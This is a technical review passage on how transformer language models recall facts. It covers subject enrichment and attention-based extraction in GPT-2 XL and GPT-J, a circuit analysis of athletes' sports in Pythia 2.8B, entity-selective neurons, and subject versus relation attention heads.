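Geva and colleagues next looked at the vector at the subject's last token, which for Beats Music is the token "Music". Vocabulary projection often gives recognizable associations there. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens for Iron Man include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". To measure this across subjects, they defined the attributes rate. For each subject, they retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that named the subject, split the text into tokens, and removed common words and short fragments. This left a set A of about 1,150 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-2 XL. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens that belong to that set:

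attributes rate = (number of the top 50 tokens that are in A) / 50

If 20 of the top 50 tokens for Beats Music were in its set, the rate would be 40 percent.

In both models, the rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the subject's first token, the token after the subject, and the end of the prompt. The embeddings could not account for this, since the mean of a subject's token embeddings had a rate of 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. Using the best single token of each name raised these rates to 19.3 and 28.6 percent, still far below the last token's rate in later layers.

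To find out where the associations come from, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token, then did the same with ten attention layers. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing early MLP layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30 percent. The MLP layers also contain recognizable pieces of the answer. For Beats Music, one component of the layer 20 MLP update gives high scores to "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "software". These results are the main evidence that early MLP layers carry out subject enrichment, and they place enrichment earlier in the network than the middle layers that causal tracing had emphasized.

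Some of the 88 percent may reflect damage from zero ablation itself. The attention result is a partial control, because zeroing the same number of attention layers did much less harm.

The attributes rate can also count words that are related to the subject but are not facts about it. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Any of these would count if it appeared in a retrieved paragraph about him. A high rate therefore shows that the vector encodes many related words, but not that they include the attribute the prompt asks for.

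### How the answer reaches the last token

For the final step, Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to what each attention layer adds at the last token of the prompt. A layer has an extraction event when the highest-scoring token in its output is the one the model finally predicts, such as "Apple" in the attention output at "by". In GPT-2 XL, 68.2 percent of queries had an event in at least one attention layer and 31.3 percent had one in at least one MLP layer, compared with 76.7 and 41 percent in GPT-J. The attention events occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject hurt the prediction most, so the information that moves there is probably the attribute itself.

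The attention heads do more than copy the token that scores highest in the subject's vector. For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked where the attribute ranked in the projection of that vector. Its average rank was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens, while in the attention output it ranked first by definition. A few very poor ranks can raise an average, so the typical rank may be better than this. Either the subject's vector encodes "Apple" in a form that doesn't show up in the projection and the head converts it, or the head's own weights help link Beats Music to Apple.

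Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues fed subject vectors from early layers into the later attention layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent. Using early vectors from the other positions lowered it less. Much of the preparation happens in the first layer, since vectors taken after it worked far better than raw embeddings at every position. For the non-subject tokens, they raised the extraction rate from 0.05 to 0.59.

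They also repeated the extraction experiment with some connections to the last token blocked. The table gives the share of queries that still had an extraction event in an attention layer.

| Positions blocked from the last token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All tokens outside the subject, including the last token itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
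| Everything except the subject's last token and the prompt's last token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except the first position | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2 XL, keeping only the two positions that are essential according to the account worked better than blocking either the subject or everything outside it. GPT-J fits the account less well, because it did better when only the whole subject was available. Other subject tokens may matter more in GPT-J, or the special role of the first position may be distorting the comparison again.

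So in "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers add associations to the vector at "Music", and the relation moves from "is owned" to "by". Upper attention heads at "by" then use the relation to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

### Queries with no extraction event

No attention layer produced an extraction event for 31.8 percent of the queries in GPT-2 XL and 23.3 percent in GPT-J. In some of these cases, an MLP layer extracted the answer instead. Geva and colleagues put such cases at 10.2 percent in GPT-2 XL, but it is unclear from their wording whether this is a share of all queries or only of those with an MLP event. Depending on the reading, between 22 and 29 percent of GPT-2 XL queries had no event of either kind, although the model answered all of them correctly.

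The definition may cause some of the gaps, because it requires the answer to rank first in the output of a single layer. Four attention layers could each raise the score of "Apple" without any of them ranking it first, and the model would still predict it from their sum.

Other work suggests that late MLP layers play a larger role than this account gives them. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) traced individual MLP and attention neurons in Llama 2 7B on 889 queries such as "Mozart's mother is". The vector at "Mozart" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so it can't determine whether the answer is Maria or Leopold. According to Yu and colleagues, later MLP and attention neurons at the relation and at the end of the prompt combine Mozart's features with the relation to produce the name. Fierro and colleagues found that in two of their multilingual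 models, late MLP layers often produced the answer when no earlier attention layer had, though attention still dominated in English. Extraction by attention heads is therefore the most common route that Geva and colleagues could detect, but probably not the only one.

### How much rests on vocabulary projection

The attributes rate, the extraction events and the rank of 999.5 all depend on vocabulary projection. The knockout results don't, because they measure the model's actual output. If projection were badly misleading, it would undermine much of the evidence on what the information contains, but not the evidence on when it moves.

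Geva and colleagues doubt that a poor approximation could explain the whole rise in the attributes rate, since the rate is low for the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. This is a reasonable argument that enrichment happens, but it doesn't establish when. For the subject "iPod Classic", the layer 25 vector in GPT-2 XL gives high scores to tokens such as "Edition" and "Series", and "Apple" appears among the listed tokens only at layer 35. The connection to Apple might have been encoded much earlier, in a form that the output map doesn't pick up.

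Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured the timing without projection. They took the subject's vectors after a given layer and reused them in all later layers, so that the model stopped processing the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, could still give the right answer when they did this after layer 4.6, on average. For Qwen3 8B, which has 36, the average was about layer 8. These are different models, so the results don't give exact timing for GPT-2 XL, but they suggest that the attributes rate can keep rising long after the subject's vector contains enough to answer the question.

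The projection works better at the end of the prompt. In the patching experiment with France and Germany, the layers where the transplanted vector began to carry the answer matched the peaks in the extraction rate for English. This is independent evidence that extraction events mark the point where the answer becomes available.

### Information that gets around the block

Knockout removes connections only inside its window. If the token "owned" copies something about Beats Music in layer 3, then blocking "by" from attending to "Music" in layers 20 to 28 leaves that copy available. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they block several layers at once because of it. They also argue that a connection is critical if cutting it does a lot of damage, even when some information gets through another way. That holds for the large drops they report, but a small drop is harder to interpret, since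 the connection may be unimportant or the information may already have passed.

Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers and found the same two peaks, except that blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 XL caused no noticeable change, perhaps because the relation's information moves over several layers. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that in models that also process images and sound, other connections easily bypassed the block when the window was one or three layers, while a window of eleven made it hard to tell which layers mattered. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which uses knockout on a different task, adds that the method needs controls that block other connections in the same layers. Geva and colleagues did something close to this by comparing blocking the subject with blocking the relation and with stopping the last token from attending to itself.

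There is now direct evidence that information about the subject leaves its position early. Hochman and colleagues searched for a minimal series of layers that had to process the subject's vectors, while the layers in between received vectors from a different subject. In 50.1 percent of cases in Llama and 63.8 percent in Qwen, at least one layer in the series had to both pass information to later tokens and prepare the vector for the next layer. In about 15 percent of all the series they found, layer 0 had to do both. They also tried supplying only the finished vector to the later layers, with a different subject's vectors in all the earlier ones. This failed in 44.5 percent of cases in Llama, though some of those failures may come from the wrong subject's information, which the earlier layers still pass on. Still, enrichment and transfer overlap in time more than the three-step description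 suggests.

### Correct answers without recall

Geva and colleagues kept only correct answers and treated them as recalled facts, but a model can also be right by other means. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model could complete with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. They found that the model may have relied on a shortcut in 510 of the 1,209 GPT-2 XL queries. In 355 of these, the answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens even when a generic word such as "he" or "it" replaced the subject. The name was also a clue in 20 of those 355. With another check, which partly overlaps with this one, they found about 365 queries about subjects so obscure that the model probably had not memorized the fact. Their filters detect available shortcuts but don't show whether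 the model used them.

Some answers may need no information about the subject, which may help explain why 30.2 percent of queries in GPT-2 XL still had an extraction event when attention to the subject was blocked.

Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of prompts for each way of answering. The exact-recall prompts had a well-known subject, a correct answer that the model gave consistently across paraphrases, and no sign of a shortcut. The guesswork prompts had obscure subjects and answers that changed with the wording. They used ordinary Wikipedia sentences as a baseline and repeated the knockouts in GPT-2 XL with the original settings.

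| Prompts | Largest drop, subject blocked | Largest drop, early layers of other positions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CounterFact sample | 60% | 45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | as low as 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

On prompts about invented people such as "Serok Nuvrome", where the model has nothing to recall, blocking the subject made little or no difference. The extraction rate was also higher for exact recall than in the original sample. Limiting the sample to likely recall therefore strengthens the account's claims about the subject. The relation's early contribution becomes weaker, and Saynova and colleagues think the original figure averaged recall with guesswork. However, their exact-recall set is narrow, with 1,322 prompts covering only 191 facts from seven relations.

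Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, also studied wrong answers. They asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 questions and blocked attention to the subject. For 1,406 of the wrong answers, this changed the model's output more than it did, on average, for correct answers. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of" followed by "Chicago", a city that training text often mentions with Obama. These errors depended on the same layers and positions as correct answers. The similarity in attention follows from how they sorted the answers, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, but a similarity also appeared when they corrupted the vectors at the subject and at the last token. The other 7,381 wrong answers depended much less on the subject.

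The three steps thus describe how a model retrieves a strong association, true or false, but they don't describe every failure. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) examined questions that models got wrong despite having the knowledge, and found that in most of them the correct answer never emerged in the intermediate layers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) studied Mamba models, which move information between positions without standard attention. It obtained similar results whether or not it limited the queries to those that each model answered correctly, so the pattern is less likely to come from selecting correct answers.

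### Facts in MLP layers and in attention heads

If the attention heads only moved attributes that MLP layers had already supplied, it would make sense to say that the fact is in the MLP layers. Geva and colleagues found that the heads contain such links too. They combined each head's value and output matrices into one matrix W and placed it between two copies of the embedding matrix E:

G = Eᵀ W E

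G has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "iPod" and "Apple" approximates how much the head raises the score of "Apple" when it attends to "iPod". In head 3 of layer 37 in GPT-2 XL, the entry for "Apple" is among the highest in the row for "iPod". Geva and colleagues counted a head as encoding a subject–attribute pair if the attribute was among the top ten entries for any of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

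This evidence is weaker than the MLP result. The matrix describes what a head would do with raw embeddings, but a real head works on vectors that many layers have already changed. Geva and colleagues also did not remove the matching weights to see whether the answers disappeared. Some of the pairs are closer to hints than to facts. One head links "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "von" to "German", and another links the "van" in Philippus van Limborch to "Amsterdam". Saynova and colleagues found name-based shortcuts like these in the same set of queries. But the link between iPod and Apple is a factual association, and early MLP layers and late heads may both contribute to it.

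Transformers don't have to store facts in MLP layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that in an idealized model, either an MLP or a set of attention heads can select the right attribute from a subject's vector. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer, attention-only model that recalls facts correctly. Trained models also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token.

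The layers needed for a fact are not fixed, even within one model. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama needed to process the subject in several layers, but could skip at least one layer in a third of cases. For about 80 percent of facts in both Llama and Qwen, they also found a second, deeper series of layers that gave the same answer. It is unclear whether the models normally use these alternatives.

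The question of where a fact is stored may therefore have more than one correct answer. If one automated method selected early MLP layers for the owner of Beats Music and another selected a few upper attention heads, Geva and colleagues' results would be compatible with both, because the MLP layers would matter for enrichment and the attention heads for extraction. To use their account as a standard, researchers have to specify which step a method should locate.

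## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

Geva and colleagues traced the three steps across many kinds of fact at once, so their results are averages. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) instead studied how one model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. Pythia 2.8B is an open model with 32 layers. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum, they reported that they had traced the lookup to five MLP layers but had mostly failed to explain how those layers carry it out.

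### Fifteen hundred athletes and three sports

The team wanted to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread across many neurons that also contribute to other features. Facts seemed a good place to look for it, because a model benefits from storing as many as it can. The model also has to combine the tokens in a name, because "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" share tokens but refer to unrelated people. It therefore usually can't store a person's attributes in a single token's embedding.

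Each prompt gave one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then the same sentence about another athlete with the sport left out. Without the example, the model gave substantial probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. The team chose golf because it would not favour any of the three possible answers: baseball, basketball and American football.

The dataset contains about 1,500 athletes, selected from several thousand in Wikidata because the model gave their correct sport a probability above 50 percent. The full model scores 100 percent on this set by construction. The filter can let in lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among the three sports for 1,000 unknown athletes would be right about 333 times. Requiring high confidence makes lucky guesses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

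### From the output back to one head

The Google DeepMind team began at the output and worked backwards with path patching. They took each attention head and MLP layer at the last token of the prompt and replaced its output with the one from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. They made this replacement only where the output enters the final output map. For Tim Duncan, a basketball player, the replacement might come from the prompt about George Brett, who played baseball. They then measured the change in the logit difference between the two sports. Only a few components had much direct effect.

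The six attention heads with the largest effects mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise, they tended to attend to a line break or the start-of-text marker, as heads often do when there is nothing to copy. L19H24 (head 24 in layer 19) was consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players. Because these heads push the output directly towards the right sport, the team concluded that the vector at the name must already encode that sport.

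They next patched the components that feed these heads. Much of what the second to sixth most important heads read at the name came from one earlier head, L16H20. At the last token of the name, this head attends mostly to that same token and writes information that the later heads read. It also copies the sport from the name towards the output at the end of the prompt. Its input comes largely from earlier MLP layers at the name.

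Once a head's attention weights are fixed, what it copies is a linear function of the vector it reads. The team could therefore build a linear probe from the model's own weights, without training one. The score for sport s is

score(s) = uₛᵀ W (h − h̄)

where h is the vector at the last token of the name, h̄ is its average over athletes, W combines the value and output matrices of L16H20, and uₛ is the output map's vector for that sport. The probe picks the sport with the highest score. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent.

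Part of the loss occurs because the probe always reads the last token of the name, while L16H20 sometimes reads an earlier one. The team suspects that the model can identify some people before their name is complete, for instance after four of five tokens. Causal tracing had revealed similar exceptions, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

A probe built from weights needs no labelled examples and is harder to overfit than a trained one. For much of the project, however, the team used an ordinary trained probe, having already guessed from patching and earlier studies that the last name token was the right place to look. They added the path-patching analysis later to make the argument more rigorous. The study therefore supports the account of Geva and colleagues with a different method, but it did not reach the same conclusion independently.

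The 98 percent figure also depends on using accuracy as the metric. The team chose accuracy because they think the later heads mostly amplify the signal from L16H20, which makes the model more confident without changing which sport ranks first. An automated method designed to preserve the model's full probability distribution would have to keep those heads, and keeping them would be correct under that metric.

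### From the name to the sport

The team applied the same probe to earlier layers to find where the sport first becomes readable. The probe's accuracy reached about 90 percent by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The team then removed parts of the model that might be unnecessary for the lookup.

One possibility was that the golf example before the name prompts the model to retrieve a sport when it reaches "Michael Jordan". The team tested this by giving the model only a start marker and the name. The probe's accuracy fell only slightly, so the model looks up the sport when it processes the name, even when no earlier text suggests it will be needed.

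The team also replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages, which again reduced accuracy only slightly. Doing the same to attention layer 0 or 1 made accuracy collapse. The first two attention layers therefore combine the parts of the name, and a stack of MLP layers at one position can then do most of the remaining computation on its own. The table shows how accuracy falls as the simplifications accumulate. Guessing among three equally common sports would give 33 percent.

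| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Everything up to layer 16 at the name, then the L16H20 probe | 98% |
| The same, with the probe applied at layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards, probe after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the probe after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1, probe after layer 15 | 90% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1, probe after layer 6 | 81% |

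According to the Google DeepMind team, MLP layer 1 seems to help the later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to extract a sport at all, but to matter little for which sport they extract.

For athletes whose names have exactly two tokens, the first part of the circuit becomes simpler still. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer read the same input, so MLP layer 0 sees only the embedding of its own token and works as a second embedding table. The team also fixed the attention weights at their averages. The vector that enters layer 2 is then

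x = f(first name) + g(last name) + b

where f and g are lookup tables with one entry per token, and b is a constant that comes from the start marker. The two tables place their entries in different subspaces, so the model can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname. Fixing the attention weights cost little accuracy beyond the loss from removing MLP layer 1.

In the simplified circuit, attention layers 0 and 1 join the tokens of the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a linear map reads it out. This version is 86 percent accurate on two-token names. A probe trained on the summed tokens was right about 50 percent of the time. Some surnames belong to only one famous athlete, and the model may also associate certain kinds of names with certain sports. The MLP layers supply most of the remaining accuracy.

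This circuit is more specific than the three steps of Geva and colleagues because it separates joining the parts of the name from looking up the attribute. It is also narrower, since the prompts all ask for a sport and so can't show how the model selects among attributes. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined that selection and described several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up.

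### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues suggest treating the output of the early MLP layers as a multi-token embedding. In their view, the early layers turn a name that spans several tokens into a vector, as the embedding table does for a single token, and directions in that vector represent attributes such as playing basketball. They estimate that these vectors form largely within the first 10 to 20 percent of a model's layers. They expect the idea to apply to facts that depend on recognizing an entity, but not necessarily to recall that takes several steps, such as naming the capital of the country where someone was born.

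Anthropic ran a check with another kind of tool, which decomposed activations into sparse features, directions that are each active on only a small share of inputs. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the feature that contributed most for a basketball player at layer 9 also responded to words such as "layup" and "point guard". Babe Ruth and Serena Williams gave corresponding features for baseball and tennis. This shows that the sport was present at the name by layer 9, but not which earlier layers put it there.

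The early layers do more than build such embeddings. If that were all they did, their activations would depend only on nearby words. Nanda and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by removing all but the last few tokens before each position and comparing the resulting vectors with the originals. In the earliest layers, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, where 1 would mean that the vectors pointed in the same direction. It declined gradually between layers 0 and 10 and was especially low at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of". The earlier text still makes little difference to the sport lookup.

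### How five MLP layers might do the lookup

The simplified circuit still contains about 50,000 neurons, and the team wanted to know what they compute. The task requires a logical AND. "Michael" alone doesn't identify Jordan, and neither does "Jordan". A single neuron could compute the AND by activating only when both tokens are present, for example with

activation = max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

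which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 if either part is missing. One such neuron for every athlete would be easy to interpret but would use up neurons quickly.

Under the team's single-step hypothesis, athletes can share neurons. A neuron might respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and by accident also to Tim Jordan. Each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so the neurons' outputs add up on the correct facts and the accidental contributions mostly cancel out. In the strong form of the hypothesis, each neuron reads the name directly and writes out everything the model stores about the person. The five layers would then work in parallel, and the same neurons would matter for every fact about Michael Jordan.

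The Google DeepMind team found evidence against each of these claims. When they cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers but left each layer's connection to the later heads intact, performance fell significantly, especially for connections from layer 2, so the layers build on one another. The team notes that the drop could also occur if layer 2 just transforms every name in the same fixed way and later layers have learned to expect it.

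They also collected nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his league, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. They ablated the neurons in layers 2 to 6 one at a time and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons served every fact, the effects would be strongly correlated across facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between his draft year and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers only one person, and other neurons may compensate for an ablated one, but under the single-step hypothesis neurons should be independent enough for the test to work.

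The last test asked where the AND is computed. The team defined a neuron's non-linear excess for a name as

E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

where E is the average activation over names of that form. A neuron that simply adds up contributions from the two tokens has an excess of zero, while the AND neuron above has an excess of 1. By comparing the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function, they could tell whether the neuron computed the AND itself or passed on one that earlier layers had computed. The ANDs computed by the neurons that write directly to L16H20 accounted for a median of only about 23 percent of the total effect. The team made many subjective choices in designing this measure and warns against relying on it too heavily, but it agrees with the other two tests.

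Their other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", begins with a problem in the input. Because the joined name is a sum,

x(Michael Jordan) + x(Tim Duncan) = x(Michael Duncan) + x(Tim Jordan)

Any linear score that is high for the two real players must therefore also be high for at least one of the mixed names. The first few MLP layers might solve this by hashing, or turning each name into a vector almost unrelated to those of other names, even names that share a token with it. Later layers could then recognize the hashed vectors and add the sport. In the strong form of this hypothesis, the early layers hash known and unknown names alike, and a probe can't do better than chance until the lookup begins.

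The results contradict the strong form. Probes trained after each layer improved fairly smoothly, with a significant increase between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for invented combinations as early as layer 1. But the layers do break up the sum. To measure this, the Google DeepMind team divided the distance between the two sides of the equation by the distance for unrelated unknown names. The ratio is 0 if the structure is fully intact and 1 if it is completely gone. For the outputs of most MLP layers, the ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7. In the residual stream, it rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

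A weaker version, in which the early layers hash names but also add some information about the sport, fits all these results, but it would fit many others too. One experiment initially excited a member of the team. It removed from each athlete's vector everything shared with the other athletes, and a neuron could still detect baseball players better than chance. The team later realized that when the vectors are noisy, this procedure can leave some of the shared baseball signal behind, so the result did not distinguish between the hypotheses.

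### A baseball neuron

That neuron was L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), the clearest exception to the diffuse pattern. Given one baseball player and one other athlete, it activated more strongly for the baseball player about 89 percent of the time. When the Google DeepMind team replaced its activation with the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85 to 75 percent. Setting the activation to zero instead raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57 percent, so the neuron's apparent importance depends heavily on the type of ablation.

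The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal already in its input. When the researchers removed the parts of the input that matched that signal, the neuron still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83 percent of the time, so it probably also contributes to the lookup. It also responds to some text about cricket and to "External" in "External Links".

An automated method that selected this neuron would have found something real, but not the lookup. The model still usually gives the right answer without the neuron, and the neuron does not distinguish basketball players from football players.

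### Why there may be nothing more to find

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that the difficulty may lie in the task. The team distinguishes macrofeatures (such as an edge in a picture), which many examples share and which could help with new cases, from microfeatures (such as being Michael Jordan), which are specific to one or a few examples.

In a task of pure memorization, earlier examples do not help with new ones. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Such a task has no macrofeatures that help to predict the answer, because if it had any, a model could use them to generalize. The only general things the network's intermediate states can represent are therefore the partly formed answer and irrelevant properties such as a first name. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1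 for the baseball player Aaron Judge is a small lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of them. Writing out these tables would describe the computation exactly without explaining it. On this argument, circuit analysis cannot produce its usual result, a graph of meaningful steps, for pure lookup.

The team acknowledges that the argument applies less well to athletes, because some names give clues to the sport. They call such cases memorization with rules of thumb and compare them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but the exceptions have to be learned individually. There may be intermediate features to find for the part that relies on rules.

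It also leaves open how a network arranges its microfeatures. A network could devote one neuron to each person, which would be easy to interpret, and Nanda and colleagues dismissed this only as very inefficient. They also had some experimental evidence. Small networks trained to memorize random labels for pairs of numbers were no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though the researchers knew all the data. When a commenter, LawrenceC, noticed that these experiments were missing from the fourth post, Nanda and colleagues told him they had left them out because the results were uniformly negative. He agreed that there might be no good mechanistic explanation to find, and hoped that the more interesting parts of a model's reasoning would not depend on this kind of memorization.

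### Single neurons for famous names

More recent work suggests that some models do come close to having one neuron per entity, at least for famous entities. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one name across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They took the top-ranked neuron for each of 200 popular entities, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

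Some neuron always ranks first for an entity, so the researchers tested whether the top-ranked neurons affected recall. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalized score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By this kind of test, 131 of the 200 neurons had a selective effect, including 26 of the 48 for people. In another test, the researchers replaced the name in each question with "X", gave that token an average entity vector and activated the named entity's neuron. A correct answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3 percent of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated a different entity's neuron.

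Suppressing Obama's neuron affected many facts about him together, which conflicts with the low correlations among Michael Jordan's facts in Pythia. Several differences could explain this. The model is different, the 200 entities are much better known than most athletes, and flipping a neuron's sign is a more drastic change than setting it to its average. Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects in other model families, and did not test Pythia. They also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the 63.3 percent figure.

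Some of the neurons may respond to words more than to entities. The published list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and does the same for Troy and Helen of Troy. But most misspellings of Obama's name and several translations of "Paris" led to the same neuron as the original, which would not be explained by a neuron that matches only one string of tokens.

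Even if the result holds up, it covers only the step in which the model recognizes who is meant. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons they found as access points to facts that other parts of the network supply. It would still be unknown how a model gets from recognizing Obama to producing his wife's name.

Another approach is to construct MLPs that store a chosen set of facts, as *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does. This avoids having to interpret a trained lookup. Researchers know how the facts got into such a network, but a trained model may store them differently.

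### Layers without neurons as a reference

For athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B, hand analysis supplies a token position, a range of layers and a linear map that reads the answer, but no list of neurons or weights. The team studied 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons, and they expect the model to know more than 50,000 facts, so they had far too little data to determine what each neuron does. If two automated methods choose different neurons in layers 2 to 6, this study cannot show which is better.

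The range of layers is also approximate. The Google DeepMind team say they could have ended the lookup at almost any layer from 4 to 15, because accuracy rises fairly continuously. They stopped at 6 because the gains start to diminish around layer 5, and they think the later MLP layers only amplify the output of the earlier ones. But when they patched the inputs of L16H20, MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had particularly large effects. An automated method that ranks layers by such effects would return those three, and scoring it against layers 2 to 6 would mark them as errors, even though the method measured the same effects as the team.

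Amplification probably isn't the whole explanation. By the team's reasoning, it should raise the model's confidence without changing its accuracy, but including the layers up to 15 raised accuracy from 85 to 94 percent. The later layers may add information about some athletes, or rewrite it in a form that the probe can classify more accurately. A fair test would therefore penalize a method for missing all of layers 2 to 6, but not for adding later MLP layers at the same token. Researchers who later reused the athlete data in newer models had to choose the layers again, because these layer numbers apply only to Pythia.

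About a year after the posts appeared, Nanda commented that the project's results were fairly negative and that he took them as a reason to move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He still counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased, and he regretted that few people had built on it. His trust applies to the three-part circuit, which is the part others can use as a reference.

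Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, proposed a way to identify the weights involved. Researchers could retrain MLP layers 2 to 6 with one athlete's sport changed, penalize any unnecessary change, and see which weights moved. Nanda replied that this has the same problem as ROME, because researchers could not tell from the changed weights whether training had altered the stored fact or only overridden it.

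## Attention heads for subjects and for relations

The study of athletes did not explain how a model selects one fact about Michael Jordan from the many it has stored. Chughtai and colleagues studied this question in 2024, mostly in the same model, Pythia 2.8B. They concluded that the selection is much less direct than Geva and colleagues had proposed. Some attention heads add facts about Jordan regardless of the question, while others add sports no matter who is named in the prompt. The model outputs "basketball" because both groups of heads contribute strongly to it.

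### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

Ordinary direct logit attribution gives one number per head and output token. But a head's output at the end of the prompt is a weighted sum of vectors it copies from different positions, so Chughtai and colleagues split the number by position. Up to normalisation, a head's contribution to the logit of token t is

d(t) = Σₖ αₖ (uₜ · vₖ)

where αₖ is the attention weight on position k, vₖ is the vector the head copies from there, and uₜ is the output map's vector for t. The terms for "Michael" and "Jordan" add up to the subject's share, and the terms for "plays the sport of" add up to the relation's share.

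Chughtai and colleagues averaged these shares over all prompts with the same relation. A head is a subject head for that relation if the subject's share of the correct answer's logit is more than ten times the relation's share, and a relation head if the relation's share is more than ten times the subject's. All other heads are mixed heads. For example, a head that adds 1.2 to the logit for "basketball" from the subject and 0.1 from the relation would be a subject head, but if it added 0.2 from the relation, it would be mixed. They admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

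They also tracked wrong answers. For each prompt, they listed other things associated with the subject, such as "NBA" and "Lakers" for Kobe Bryant, and other possible answers to the question, such as "tennis" and "golf". GPT-4 drafted the lists and the researchers edited them. Tracking wrong answers distinguishes a head that raises only "basketball" from one that raises every sport, even if both add the same amount to the right answer.

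### Heads that answer a different question

On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds significantly to "basketball". One such head, L22H17, attends strongly to Jordan's name regardless of the relation, and less strongly to the names of athletes in other sports. The Google DeepMind team had already found it important for basketball players. L16H20, the head behind that team's probe, is also a subject head for sports. L17H2 is a subject head for countries, and its top tokens include "USA" for Jordan and "Italy" for the Colosseum.

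These heads are loosely specialized. L21H9 gives "basketball" for Jordan and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but "fight" for the Colosseum. When Chughtai and colleagues ran it on 10,000 CounterFact prompts, its strongest outputs also included words for beer, guns and stocks.

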